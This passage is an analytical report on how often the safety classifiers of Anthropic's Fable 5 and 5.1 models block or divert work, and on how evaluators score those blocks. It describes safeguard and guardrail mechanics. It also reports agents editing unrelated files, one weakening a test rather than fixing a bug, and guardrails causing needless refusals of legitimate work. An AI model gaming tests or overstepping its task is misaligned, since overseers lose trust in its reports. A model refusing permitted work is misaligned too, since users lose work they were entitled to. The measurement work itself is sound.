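The classifiers in these papers detect requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which few people make. Fable 5's classifiers cover much more ordinary work, and at launch they intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic reported in its launch post that "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all".

The post describes this as early data. It doesn't give a sample size or time period, define a session, or break the figure down by product. Because the post appeared on launch day, the data must come from before general release, probably from early-access customers or Anthropic's own staff, who may have used the model differently from the public. Early testers of a coding model, for instance, are likely to write a lot of code and ask few medical questions.

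Set beside 0.05% of queries, 5% of sessions looks like a hundredfold increase. How much of it is real depends on how long the sessions are:

| Requests per session | Share of requests flagged, if 5% of sessions have a flag |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

These conversions assume that flags are independent. If flags cluster, each affected session contains several, and the request rates are higher. The post doesn't include enough information to choose between the rows, so the launch figure can't show how much more often Fable 5's safeguards fire than their predecessors did.

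The rate also depends on the mix of subjects, which differs between test suites and live traffic. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis saw fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

Anthropic adds that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. That is a reasonable claim about answer quality, because the two models have the same weights. But it doesn't account for users who avoided a subject because they expected a block, and their sessions would count among the 95%.

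### The August update: 85% fewer biology fallbacks

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with a rewritten constitution that describes benign uses in detail. Anthropic reported that "in our testing" the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. That reduction is relative to the number of biology fallbacks under the earlier classifier, so readers can't calculate from it how many requests or sessions still fall back. Anthropic published the figure when it announced the update, so it came from a test before or during the rollout and doesn't cover the weeks of use afterwards.

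Anthropic later described the same result for a narrower group than all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch page for the next version, states that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Professional biology requests still went to Opus after the update, so if the 85% applies only to elementary questions, biology fallbacks as a whole fell by less.

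According to a footnote to the August post, fallbacks of *all* kinds fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the API platform. Readers can use these numbers to estimate what people were doing when the safeguards fired.

If only biology fallbacks changed, and they fell by 85% on every product, then biology's share of all fallbacks before the update equals the proportional fall in total fallbacks divided by 0.85. For Claude.ai, where the total fell by 67%, that share is 0.67 / 0.85, or about 79%.

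| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Implied biology share before | Left of every 100 fallbacks | Implied biology share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 33 | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 45 | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 83 | 4% |
| API platform | 7% | 8% | 93 | 1% |

On this estimate, about four in five fallbacks in the consumer app were about biology, compared with one in five in the coding agent. The update therefore helped people with health questions a lot and programmers very little. A single company-wide figure would not have shown this difference. The 85% figure doesn't show it either, because it leaves out the fallbacks that the update didn't affect.

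The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product. Claude.ai probably gets more everyday health questions than the other products, and the update targeted those. If biology fallbacks fell by 95% there, biology's earlier share of fallbacks was 71%. If they fell by only 70% on Claude Code, its share there was 24%. Whatever the exact figure, biology made up at least 67% of fallbacks on Claude.ai and at least 55% on Cowork before the update, as long as nothing else changed, because biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100%. If the September wording is the accurate one and professional biology requests fell back as often as before, the third column covers only elementary and medical questions, and biology's full share was larger.

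The API figure needs more caution because Anthropic leaves fallback off by default on the API. If the footnote counts only actual switches to Opus, the 7% describes only customers who had configured fallback, and they may not be typical.

None of these percentages can be applied to the launch figure, because the 5% at launch counts sessions with any fallback, while the 67% reduction counts individual fallbacks. A 67% reduction therefore doesn't mean that fewer than 2% of Claude.ai sessions now involve a fallback. If the update removed three out of four flags from the same few sessions, the share of sessions affected would not change.

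### Fable 5.1: 60% fewer cyber interventions

About four fifths of Claude Code's fallbacks remained after the August update. Many of those presumably came from the cybersecurity classifiers, which Anthropic revised for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions in an average session from the new cyber safeguards than from the previous ones on Fable 5.

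This figure is worded as a forecast. It measures the mean number of interventions per session, so it doesn't show how many sessions the safeguards interrupt. If two sessions in 100 have five interventions each and both drop to two, interventions fall by 60%, but the safeguards still interrupt two sessions in 100. If each interrupted session has only one intervention, a 60% fall leaves six in ten of those sessions with no interruption. Anthropic doesn't report which case is closer to the truth.

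The same page also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity from interventions because interventions include justified and deliberate blocks as well as mistakes. Anthropic also changed the policy at the same time, allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards were meant to restrict. Blocks on that work under the old rules were mostly deliberate, and they disappeared because the rules changed.

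Suppose, for illustration, that the old safeguards intervened ten times per 100 sessions, and four of those interventions concerned vulnerability discovery in source code. Permitting that work removes all four. To reach a 60% reduction, the classifier then has to avoid only two of the other six, a one-third improvement on work that was already permitted or is still restricted. A security engineer would benefit as much from the policy change as from the better accuracy, but a company that does no vulnerability research would see a 33% reduction, not 60%.

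Requests to do penetration testing, generate exploits or find vulnerabilities in compiled programs still go to Opus, so someone who does only this work can expect almost no change.

### Using a language model to grade real traffic

Separating mistaken blocks from intended ones requires judging what each flagged user was trying to do. Anthropic can't have people read thousands of private coding sessions to make that judgment, so it uses a language model. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes two tests that work this way.

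For the test on vulnerability finding, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged as vulnerability discovery. A language model graded the sample using a method that reports only aggregate results to protect users' privacy. Anthropic then divided the work by whether the user was searching source code or a compiled program. People who search source code for flaws are more often defenders, who own the code, while people who search compiled programs are more often attackers, who don't. The classifiers should allow source code searches and block searches of compiled programs. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5's did, and about as much as Opus 5's did at launch.

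The other test covers everyday defensive work, such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents. Anthropic sampled general cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A language model used the written policy to classify which sessions were purely defensive, and Anthropic measured how many of those each newer model's safeguards would block. If the classifications are correct, every block is a false positive. Each model's safeguards are tested on the same sessions, so changes in what people ask for can't explain differences between models.

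This is the best evidence in the system card on mistaken blocks, and it improves on both a raw flag count and an invented prompt. However, its block rate is a share of defensive cybersecurity sessions, so it can't be compared with a share of all sessions. The people in the sample had chosen Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and they may have brought shorter jobs than people bring to Fable 5.1. The sample also excludes anyone who had already given up on Claude for security work.

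The grader's mistakes matter most when they fall on the same sessions as the classifier's. Both are language models reading the same text, and words such as "payload" may lead both to misjudge a harmless session. Suppose the classifier blocks 100 of 1,000 defensive sessions. If the grader wrongly rejects 40 of those 100 as suspicious, along with 10 of the other 900, the test set shrinks to 950 sessions with 60 blocks. The measured false positive rate is then 6.3%, though the true rate is 10%. The excluded sessions are harmless work that looks suspicious, which a study of false positives needs to include. Having security professionals label a few hundred sessions would show how large the problem is, but the card's account of these tests reports no such check.

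Requiring sessions to be *purely* defensive has a similar effect. If a team patches a flaw and then writes a small exploit to confirm the patch, its session is mixed and would probably be excluded.

The method also depends on data retention. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it would keep prompts for 30 days, partly to reduce false positives. Since September, eligible enterprises have been able to use Fable 5.1 without any retention. Graders cannot read those sessions afterwards, although Anthropic could still log how often the classifiers fired. Removing retention spares banks, hospitals and similar customers one burden of the safeguards, but makes the other burdens on them harder to measure.

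### Figures from OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published the share of requests, sessions or tasks that trigger its safeguards in production. Both run large consumer services and must have these figures. Statements that a safeguard affects "a small portion" of traffic can't replace these figures, because the phrase could mean 0.05% or 5%.

Measuring how OpenAI's safeguards affect users would take more than one number. Cunningham and colleagues describe the safeguards as another two-stage system, in which a topic filter that takes little compute looks for sensitive subjects and passes only those exchanges to a check that takes more. The mid-answer reviews of GPT-5.6 need a separate count because an answer that pauses and then resumes delays the user without being blocked. A useful report would give the share of answers that pause, the length of the pauses, and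 the share that never resume.

Nobody outside these companies can currently tell whether users of Fable 5 encounter safeguards more often than users of GPT-5.6 or Gemini. Anthropic's admission that it blocks many benign requests is not evidence that its competitors block fewer.

### What happens after a flag

The traffic figures above bear on f, but they contain no information about L, the mean loss on a flagged task.

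The system card examines one consequence of fallback in simulation. An investigator model played the user in about 720 scenarios, and a judge model scored how the system behaved. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers switched on, so cybersecurity flags triggered fallback to Opus 4.8, and biology or AI research flags triggered fallback to Opus 5. Fallback made the scores slightly worse on several measures. Anthropic attributes this to conversations continuing with a less aligned model, and notes that such a model is also less capable of giving dangerous help. The result shows that the replacement model can differ in conduct as well as ability, but the scores measure misbehaviour and not whether a legitimate user's work got done.

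Two benchmark scores on the Fable 5.1 launch page come closer to measuring lost performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its production safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic notes that Opus completed the tasks on which the safeguards intervened, which probably lowered Fable 5.1's score on such tests. If the whole gap comes from the safeguards and not from chance, f × L on this benchmark is 5.1 points. The classifiers could have fired on 10% of tasks and caused about half of those to fail, or fired on 30% and caused about one in six to fail. The page doesn't give the share of tasks flagged, so f and L can't be separated. For live traffic, Anthropic knows how often the safeguards fired but has published no score for the work.

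## Outside evaluations of models with their safeguards on

Outside evaluations include a score for each finished task, which Anthropic's traffic figures do not. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, several companies and research groups tested it on science, office work and programming. They got no answer on some tasks, and on others the answer came from Opus 4.8, the weaker model that took over flagged requests. The evaluators had to decide how to score those tasks, and on one science test their choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

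### Three ways to score a flagged task

An evaluator can drop the flagged tasks, count them as failures, or accept the fallback model's answers. As before, f is the share of tasks flagged. Let u be Fable 5's pass rate on the unflagged tasks, and b be Opus's pass rate on the flagged ones.

| Scoring rule | Resulting score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop flagged tasks | u | How good is Fable 5 at the work it is allowed to do? |
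| Count them as failures | (1 − f) × u | How much gets done through the API with fallback off? |
| Accept the fallback answer | (1 − f) × u + f × b | How much gets done with fallback on? |

None of these scores shows how much the safeguards lowered Fable 5's pass rate. Calculating that also requires m, the pass rate Fable 5 would have reached on the flagged tasks without the safeguards. A plain refusal lowers the overall pass rate by f × m, and fallback lowers it by f × (m − b). Outsiders couldn't measure m because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, asked for both models' scores on every benchmark, along with the share of tasks on which the safeguards fired. Those numbers would have been enough to estimate the drop on each benchmark.

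The score with fallback minus the score with refusals counted as failures equals f × b, the share of tasks that Opus completed as the fallback. This difference does not measure what users lose because of the safeguards. A large difference means that the safeguards fired often and that the fallback worked well.

The rule for scoring refused tasks can reverse a comparison even when refusals are rare. Fortuin and Fernandez (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, gave both models about 940 agent tasks for Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks, all of which Opus 4.8 completed. Fortuin and Fernandez dropped those 26, and on the remaining 917 Fable 5 scored 92.9 out of 100 and Opus scored 92.0. Counting the refusals as zeros would lower Fable 5's score to about 90.3, nearly two points behind Opus if Opus did about as well on those tasks as on the others.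 Using Opus's answers in place of the refusals would put Fable 5 back in front by almost a point.

The 26 dropped tasks were not a random sample. Four were defensive security reviews, such as checking a web application for vulnerabilities before putting it online, and five were routine bioinformatics jobs. Dropping them excludes the work in which a security engineer or biologist would notice the safeguards.

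When a safeguard blocks most of a test, too few answers remain to score the model reliably. In September, the biology software company LatchBio tested the next version of the model, Fable 5.1, and published the results in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. On one drug-development benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to compare the model's ability with Opus 5's because it attempted so few tasks, and those tasks differed in difficulty from the rest.

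Evaluators sometimes get their scoring rule from their software's default settings. Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes fallback to another model optional, so an evaluator who leaves it off gets refusals. Claude Code switched to Opus automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so anyone who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus's work. Endor Labs, a security company, noticed no fallbacks when it ran Fable 5 in the coding tool Cursor, but conceded that it hadn't tested its ability to detect them well enough to be certain (*Claude Fable 5 take two*, 2026).

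### A small change in the average and a large one in science

Artificial Analysis (2026) accepted the fallback answers. The company tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before launch and saw fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Most fallbacks were on science questions. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on Artificial Analysis's test of office work.

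Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam with those fallbacks included, about 7 points more than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged 9% of questions in both cases, so Fable 5's lead must come from the other 91%, where it averages about 7.7 points. If Fable 5 would have had the same lead on the flagged questions, fallback lowered its overall score by 0.09 × 7.7, or about 0.7 points. That is a small loss, but nobody outside Anthropic could check the assumption behind the estimate, and Fable 5 may be unusually strong in the fields that its classifiers cover.

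Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic work, published scores under two rules. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that it turned on fallback because the API refused so many questions, especially in biology and cybersecurity. It also calculated what Fable 5 would have scored if every refusal had counted as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives both sets of results:

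| Test | With fallback | Refusals as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, the overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

The overall index fell by only 0.22 points, while the score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, fell by about 38 points. The weights in the index explain the difference. If GPQA Diamond made up even 1% of the index, its fall alone would have lowered the index by 0.38 points, more than the actual drop, so it must have almost no weight in the index, or none. Vals AI lists it among the four tests that fallback affected most, along with Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU.

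A law firm choosing a model could reasonably ignore a drop of 0.22 points. But with fallback off, the model would score about 19 points lower for a company whose requests were half ordinary office work and half science questions like these.

The two GPQA Diamond scores also imply that the safeguards fired on about 38% to 44% of the questions. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of all the questions, because Opus answered that many correctly after Fable 5 refused. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly by itself.

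With fallback off, the safeguards lower the score of a user with such questions by 38 to 44 points, assuming an unrestricted Fable 5 would have done at least as well overall as Fable 5 and Opus combined. With fallback on, they lower it by at most 6.8 points, the difference between 93.18% and a perfect score. Although GPQA Diamond is good for detecting refusals, it is a poor test of how much users lose when a weaker model answers instead, because Opus already gets nearly everything right. The replacement could do much worse on a research problem that takes two days.

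### Recounting Agents' Last Exam

The two models have more chances to differ on longer jobs. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks that professionals had already done at work, such as parsing a company's financial filings or animating a character. An agent gets up to five hours per task. Software then checks the files it produced, usually without a language model as a judge. Claude Code running Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the 152 public tasks.

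According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's safeguards flagged about 35% of the tasks, often partway through, and Claude Code switched those tasks to Opus 4.8. The evaluators separated the switched tasks from the rest and compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex.

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched by Fable 5's safeguards | 22.8% | 23.8% |
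| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | About 24%, implied by the other two rates |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The figures in the Fable 5 column are inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks were diverted, the combined rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% would mean only about 15% were diverted.

The percentages were likely calculated on separate groups of tasks. Fable 5's 22.8% and GPT-5.5's 23.8% fit 23 and 24 passes out of 101 untouched tasks, and the 17.6% fits 9 passes out of 51 diverted tasks. The two groups add up to the full 152 tasks, and the diverted share is 34%, close to the reported 35%. But 23 and 9 make 32 passes, which is 21.1% of 152.

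The published 22.0% corresponds to about 33.5 passes. Half a pass is possible only if the evaluators ran some tasks more than once and averaged the results. Sun and colleagues repeated runs for some combinations of model and software, and in their table they mark Fable 5's score on one group of 55 tasks as such an average. That score, 20.9%, comes to 11.5 passes. The combined rate therefore probably averages repeated runs, while the split between untouched and diverted tasks counts one result per task. This explanation is reconstructed from rounded percentages, but a difference of one or two tasks accounts for the discrepancy.

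The 5.2-point gap between untouched and diverted tasks doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards, because the two groups contain different tasks, and the diverted ones might have been harder or easier for any model. GPT-5.5 provides a partial check, since Anthropic's classifiers didn't affect it. It passed about 24% of the tasks in each group, so the diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder in general. They could still have been harder or easier for Fable 5 in particular, because the classifiers picked out science tasks and models differ in what they are good at.

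Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of the full set, so 17.6% is roughly what one would expect from tasks that Opus mostly did. Fable 5 began some of these tasks before handing them to Opus, so the 17.6% reflects the combined work of both models rather than the performance of either one alone.

If Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, as it did the others, then fallback lowered the pass rate by 5.2 points on a third of the tasks, or about 1.7 points overall. Fable 5 and Opus passed 9 of the 51 diverted tasks, and 11 or 12 would have matched the rate on the others. A difference of two or three tasks is well within the range of chance. A standard 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +18 points, so the safeguards may have lowered the pass rate on these tasks a lot or not at all.

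How the diverted tasks are scored matters more here than the estimated effect of the safeguards. If those tasks are dropped, Fable 5 scores 22.8%, a point behind GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. If they count as failures, it passes 23 of 152, or 15.1%, slightly worse than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. An API customer without fallback would have gotten the 15.1% result, while someone working in Claude Code got the combined 22.0%.

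### How under 5%, 8%, 35% and nearly 100% fit together

At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. Most outside figures are higher, some far higher. But Anthropic also got a high figure when it ran Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), the Fable 5 system card reports that 20.9% of trials fell back to Opus partway through. The difference between Anthropic's launch figure and the outside figures is therefore partly due to measuring ordinary use in one case and tests in the other.

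| Work | Counted by | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (GDPval-AA) | Artificial Analysis | Task | 2% |
| Early use of Fable 5 | Anthropic | Session | Under 5% |
| Ten tests in the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Task | About 8% |
| Coding in a terminal (Terminal-Bench) | Anthropic | Trial | 20.9% |
| Long professional jobs (Agents' Last Exam) | The benchmark's evaluators | Task | About 35% |
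| GPQA Diamond | Calculated from Vals AI's scores | Question | 38–44% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI | Question | Nearly 100% |

Subject matter accounts for much of the range. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions by design. If they flagged every question in a few fields and nothing elsewhere, the flag rate on any test would equal the share of its questions from those fields. Few people ask about biology or hacking at work, so the rate would be low in ordinary sessions and high in an exam for scientists.

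A flag rate of about 35% isn't surprising for Agents' Last Exam, given how much science it contains. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a page on a later version of the benchmark, lists 122 tasks, of which 31 are in medicine and the life sciences and 14 are in the physical sciences, or 37% in total. That share is only a rough guide, because the June version had a somewhat different set of tasks and the classifiers surely didn't flag all of the science tasks and nothing else.

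Differences in the number of requests alone could produce a similar range. If a classifier flagged one request in 200 at random, about 4.9% of sessions with ten requests would contain a flag, compared with 35% of agent tasks with 86 requests. Real flags depend heavily on the topic, so the number of requests can't be the whole explanation, but it would push the figures for agents above those for conversations even if both covered the same subjects.

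Subject and length together can explain why all the figures in the table differ, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's figure was right. To work out whether 5% is the expected rate, an outsider would need the number of requests in each session and the flag rate for each subject.

Refusal rates can differ between harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, even when the subject and tasks are the same. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on the same biology tasks in two harnesses, and the model refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Pi had the higher refusal rate on every benchmark. With Opus 5, Claude Code had the higher rate on every benchmark outside biosecurity. LatchBio doesn't explain the difference, but the harnesses presumably send different text along with the same task, and the classifiers read all of it. A flag rate therefore applies to a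 particular combination of model, safeguards and harness, and an evaluator who doesn't report the harness omits a factor that can roughly triple the result.

One user's experience is even harder to reconcile with the average. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the disease modeller Mike Famulare got a fallback on the first turn of essentially every session in Claude Code. In one, he had typed only "hello!", and there were no files or tool results for the classifier to process. Neither the subject nor the length of that session explains the flag, though a few such users among thousands would hardly change an average.

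Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before the launch, and the other evaluators tested it afterwards. Anthropic can adjust a classifier at any time without changing the model's name, so some of the figures may reflect slightly different safeguards.

### Tests of later versions

Vals AI repeated its double scoring for Fable 5.1 in September, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. This time it also published, for two of the tests, how many tasks a fallback had helped with, so readers can calculate separate results for those tasks and for the rest.

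| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with fallback | 23 of 267 (9%) | 195 of 262 (74%) |
| Score with fallback | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score with refusals as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |
| Implied pass rate, fallback tasks | 16 of 23 (70%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |
| Implied pass rate, other tasks | 211 of 244 (86%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

Scores were lower on tasks with a fallback in both tests. On SRE Bench, where three quarters of the tasks had a fallback, the difference was 25 points. If the flagged tasks were no harder than the others, an unrestricted Fable 5.1 would have scored about 42% on SRE Bench instead of 23%. But the flagged tasks may well be harder, because a classifier that looks for hacking could pick out the most technical problems. Running Opus alone on both groups would help settle this. If it also passed a much smaller share of the flagged tasks, difficulty would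 explain at least part of the gap.

Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index by 1.02 points, from 67.87% to 66.85%, compared with 0.22 points for Fable 5 in June. Vals AI's set of tests has changed since then, so the larger drop doesn't mean that the newer safeguards interrupt more work. Scores on two legal benchmarks also fell by about a point each. The lost points represent tasks that a safeguard interrupted and Opus then completed, although legal research is not an obvious target for a classifier that covers biology and hacking.

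Artificial Analysis reported fallback on 8% of tasks for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 it reported that the fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens in its tests. Because the units differ, these figures are not evidence that flags became half as common. If 8 tasks in 100 fall back and are short science questions with answers of 2,000 tokens, while the other 92 average 10,000 tokens each, the fallback model writes less than 2% of the tokens. If the flags fall on long agent tasks instead, the same 8% of tasks could account for far more than 8% of the tokens.

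As with Fable 5, whether Fable 5.1's safeguards are a nuisance depends on the user's field. In *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a test on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs, as many as Opus 5. Kryukov and Petrov add that "it does security work now". By contrast, in LatchBio's 10,552 biology runs, Fable 5.1 refused all of the long tasks and nearly all tasks on biosecurity and therapeutics. It never refused questions about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write code for analysing data. But it often refused to interpret human genomes, for example to assess how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug.

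LatchBio also found that most refusals on the biosecurity tests came almost immediately, while most on the other tests came after the model had started work. In the median case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before it was blocked. In 40% of these late refusals, it had opened a file in a format biologists use for single-cell data, so the classifier may have been reacting to the data rather than the user's request. Late refusals waste the work already done, and a biologist could not have predicted them from the request.

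The leaderboards on Snorkel AI's page may show a similar divide. On Senior SWE-bench, a software engineering test, Fable 5.1 scored 34.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 39.3%, a gap of less than 5 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses scientists' own workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 40.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%, a gap of 23 points. Safeguards on biology could explain the wider gap, but the page lists no fallback rates, so we can't rule out that Opus 5.5 is just better at science.

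OpenAI's models appear on the same leaderboards, which don't report flag rates for them either. On Agents' Last Exam, an agent that produces no files scores zero, whether it refused the task or ran out of time. If GPT-6 Astra refused some tasks on safety grounds, its score would be lower, but the leaderboard wouldn't show why. Fable 5's fallbacks were unusually visible because they left a record. A comparison that adds back points lost to safeguards for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's would favour Anthropic.

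Restrictions also differ between models from the same company. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, questions about biology and chemistry do not trigger a fallback on Opus 5, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in those fields. At release, Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 with fallback. The one-point difference would hardly matter to a programmer, but Opus 5 would answer a biologist's questions that Fable 5 would pass to the older Opus 4.8.

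The evaluation company Mercor has come closest among outsiders to measuring one model under two sets of safeguards, partly by chance. It had tested the first release of Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June and brought back with a new cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Mercor then tested the second release, as it describes in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

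| Test | June release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss is in observability, which here means finding faults in running software from its logs and measurements. On the professional-services tasks, which serve as a rough control, the re-release solved 243 of 480 and the original 246. Those scores would probably have shifted too if Anthropic had changed the model itself or Mercor had changed its setup, so the new classifier is the most plausible cause of the 19-point drop. The June release already had safeguards, so the drop measures only the added effect of the stricter ones.

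Mercor doesn't report how many tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, but judging by the scores, it was probably many. The average APEX-SWE score across the two kinds of task fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3%. If diverted tasks succeed as often on average as tasks that Opus does from the start, each diversion lowers the chance of success by about 20 percentage points. To produce the 10.7-point drop, the new classifier must then have diverted roughly half of all tasks, in addition to any that the old one already caught. If it diverted fewer, each diversion must have lowered the chance of success by more than the difference between the two models, for instance because Opus had to take over an investigation that Fable 5 had left half finished.

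## Experiments that run the same agent with and without a guardrail

Mercor could compare two sets of safeguards on one model only because Anthropic happened to change them between Mercor's tests. Researchers who attach a guardrail (a safeguard that checks or steers an agent's actions) to their own agent can switch it off. Several teams have done this, and their experiments show how the same agent performs on the same task without the guardrail, which traffic figures don't show.

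### One agent, two conditions

The researchers pick an agent and a set of tasks, and restore the same starting state, such as a folder of code or a simulated kitchen, before every run. The agent does each task with and without the guardrail, ideally several times each way, because agents rarely work the same way twice. A program or a reviewer scores the finished work, and the researchers may also log steps, time and money. On legitimate tasks, the drop in completion with the guardrail estimates f × L, measured in lost tasks. The extra time and money come from the overhead o and any retries after a block. These experiments can't measure a, the work that users stop bringing, because the researchers supply the tasks.

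The two conditions must differ only in the guardrail, because the effect of any other difference could be mistaken for the guardrail's. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compares a guarded assistant, Fo, with three base models that run in a simpler harness. Fo completed 71% of everyday errands, while the base models completed 50%, 64% and 51%. With the guardrails off, Fo's harness still completed 70%. The guardrails therefore changed completion by half a point before rounding, and the harness accounts for nearly all of Fo's lead over the base models.

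### A blocked action is not a failed task

An agent that can't run one command can often find another way to do the job. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave an agent 45 computer tasks that it could complete safely or carelessly, such as clearing YouTube entries from a browser history that also held other entries. When the guardrail blocked an action, the agent received a short explanation and could propose up to two alternatives before the run ended.

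The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely both with and without the guardrail. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success, but it also ended one run on a task that the agent had completed safely without it. These changes cancelled out in the total, so only a task-by-task comparison shows them. With one run per condition, either change could be chance.

Whether a blocked agent finds another route depends partly on how much information it gets about the block. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on customer-service jobs for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The models completed 72.7% of the jobs without a guardrail and 68.9% when a blocked action returned only a notice that it had not gone through. When the notice also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly below the unguarded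 rate. The hints helped four of the five models, but the largest completed 71.2% of the jobs with hints and 75.9% without them.

Sometimes a guardrail leaves an agent no other way to complete a task. In a second test, the same team gave agents hints but only read access to most data, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success didn't fall on the telecom tasks, which required no changes to any record. The drop comes from the read-only policy itself, not from errors in enforcing it.

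### Six hundred runs of Claude Code

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) ran Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5 on 100 programming jobs, running each job three times with a guardrail and three times without. Each job combined legitimate work with one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The guardrail is a set of 15 written rules, drawn from records of earlier failures, that the agent loads when they seem relevant. The rules instruct the agent but can't block anything. Three reviewers read the records of all 600 runs.

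| | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an abnormal action, such as editing unrelated files | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Runs that needlessly refused or dropped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Mean cost per run | $0.158 | $0.162 |
| Mean time per run | 93.3 seconds | 97.0 seconds |

The reviewers also judged what the guardrail had changed in each of the 300 guarded runs. They found 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. Of the adverse effects, 25 were lost legitimate work, six were new unsafe behaviour and one was both. Another 29 runs lost legitimate work but were counted as safety gains. In total, 55 runs (18%) lost legitimate work, which is the better measure of how much the guardrail reduced helpfulness.

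Needless refusals rose by 19.3 percentage points, but the completion rate fell by only 7. One likely reason is that the unguarded agent already left some legitimate work undone in half its runs, and a run that would have been incomplete anyway can lose more work without changing the completion rate. A refusal count would therefore overstate the number of lost jobs, while the completion rate misses partial losses. The 95% interval for the change in completion runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the drop isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could be large.

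Mean cost was 2.5% higher with the guardrail, but that average includes runs that left work unfinished. Dividing mean cost by the share of runs that completed all the legitimate work gives about 32 cents per completed job without the guardrail and 39 cents with it, a rise of 20%. The comparison reverses if a job counts only when the agent also handled the troublesome step correctly and did nothing abnormal. By that standard, the guardrail raised the success rate from 21.7% to 35.0% and cut the cost per success from 73 cents to 46. The second calculation would probably be preferred by a user whose agent had weakened a test instead of fixing the bug it exposed.

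The reviewers could tell which runs had the guardrail because its instructions appear in the records, and this may have influenced their judgments. All 100 jobs used the same code repository. Every job also contained a trap, so the experiment can't show how often the guardrail interferes with jobs that don't have one.

### From a false alarm to a lost task

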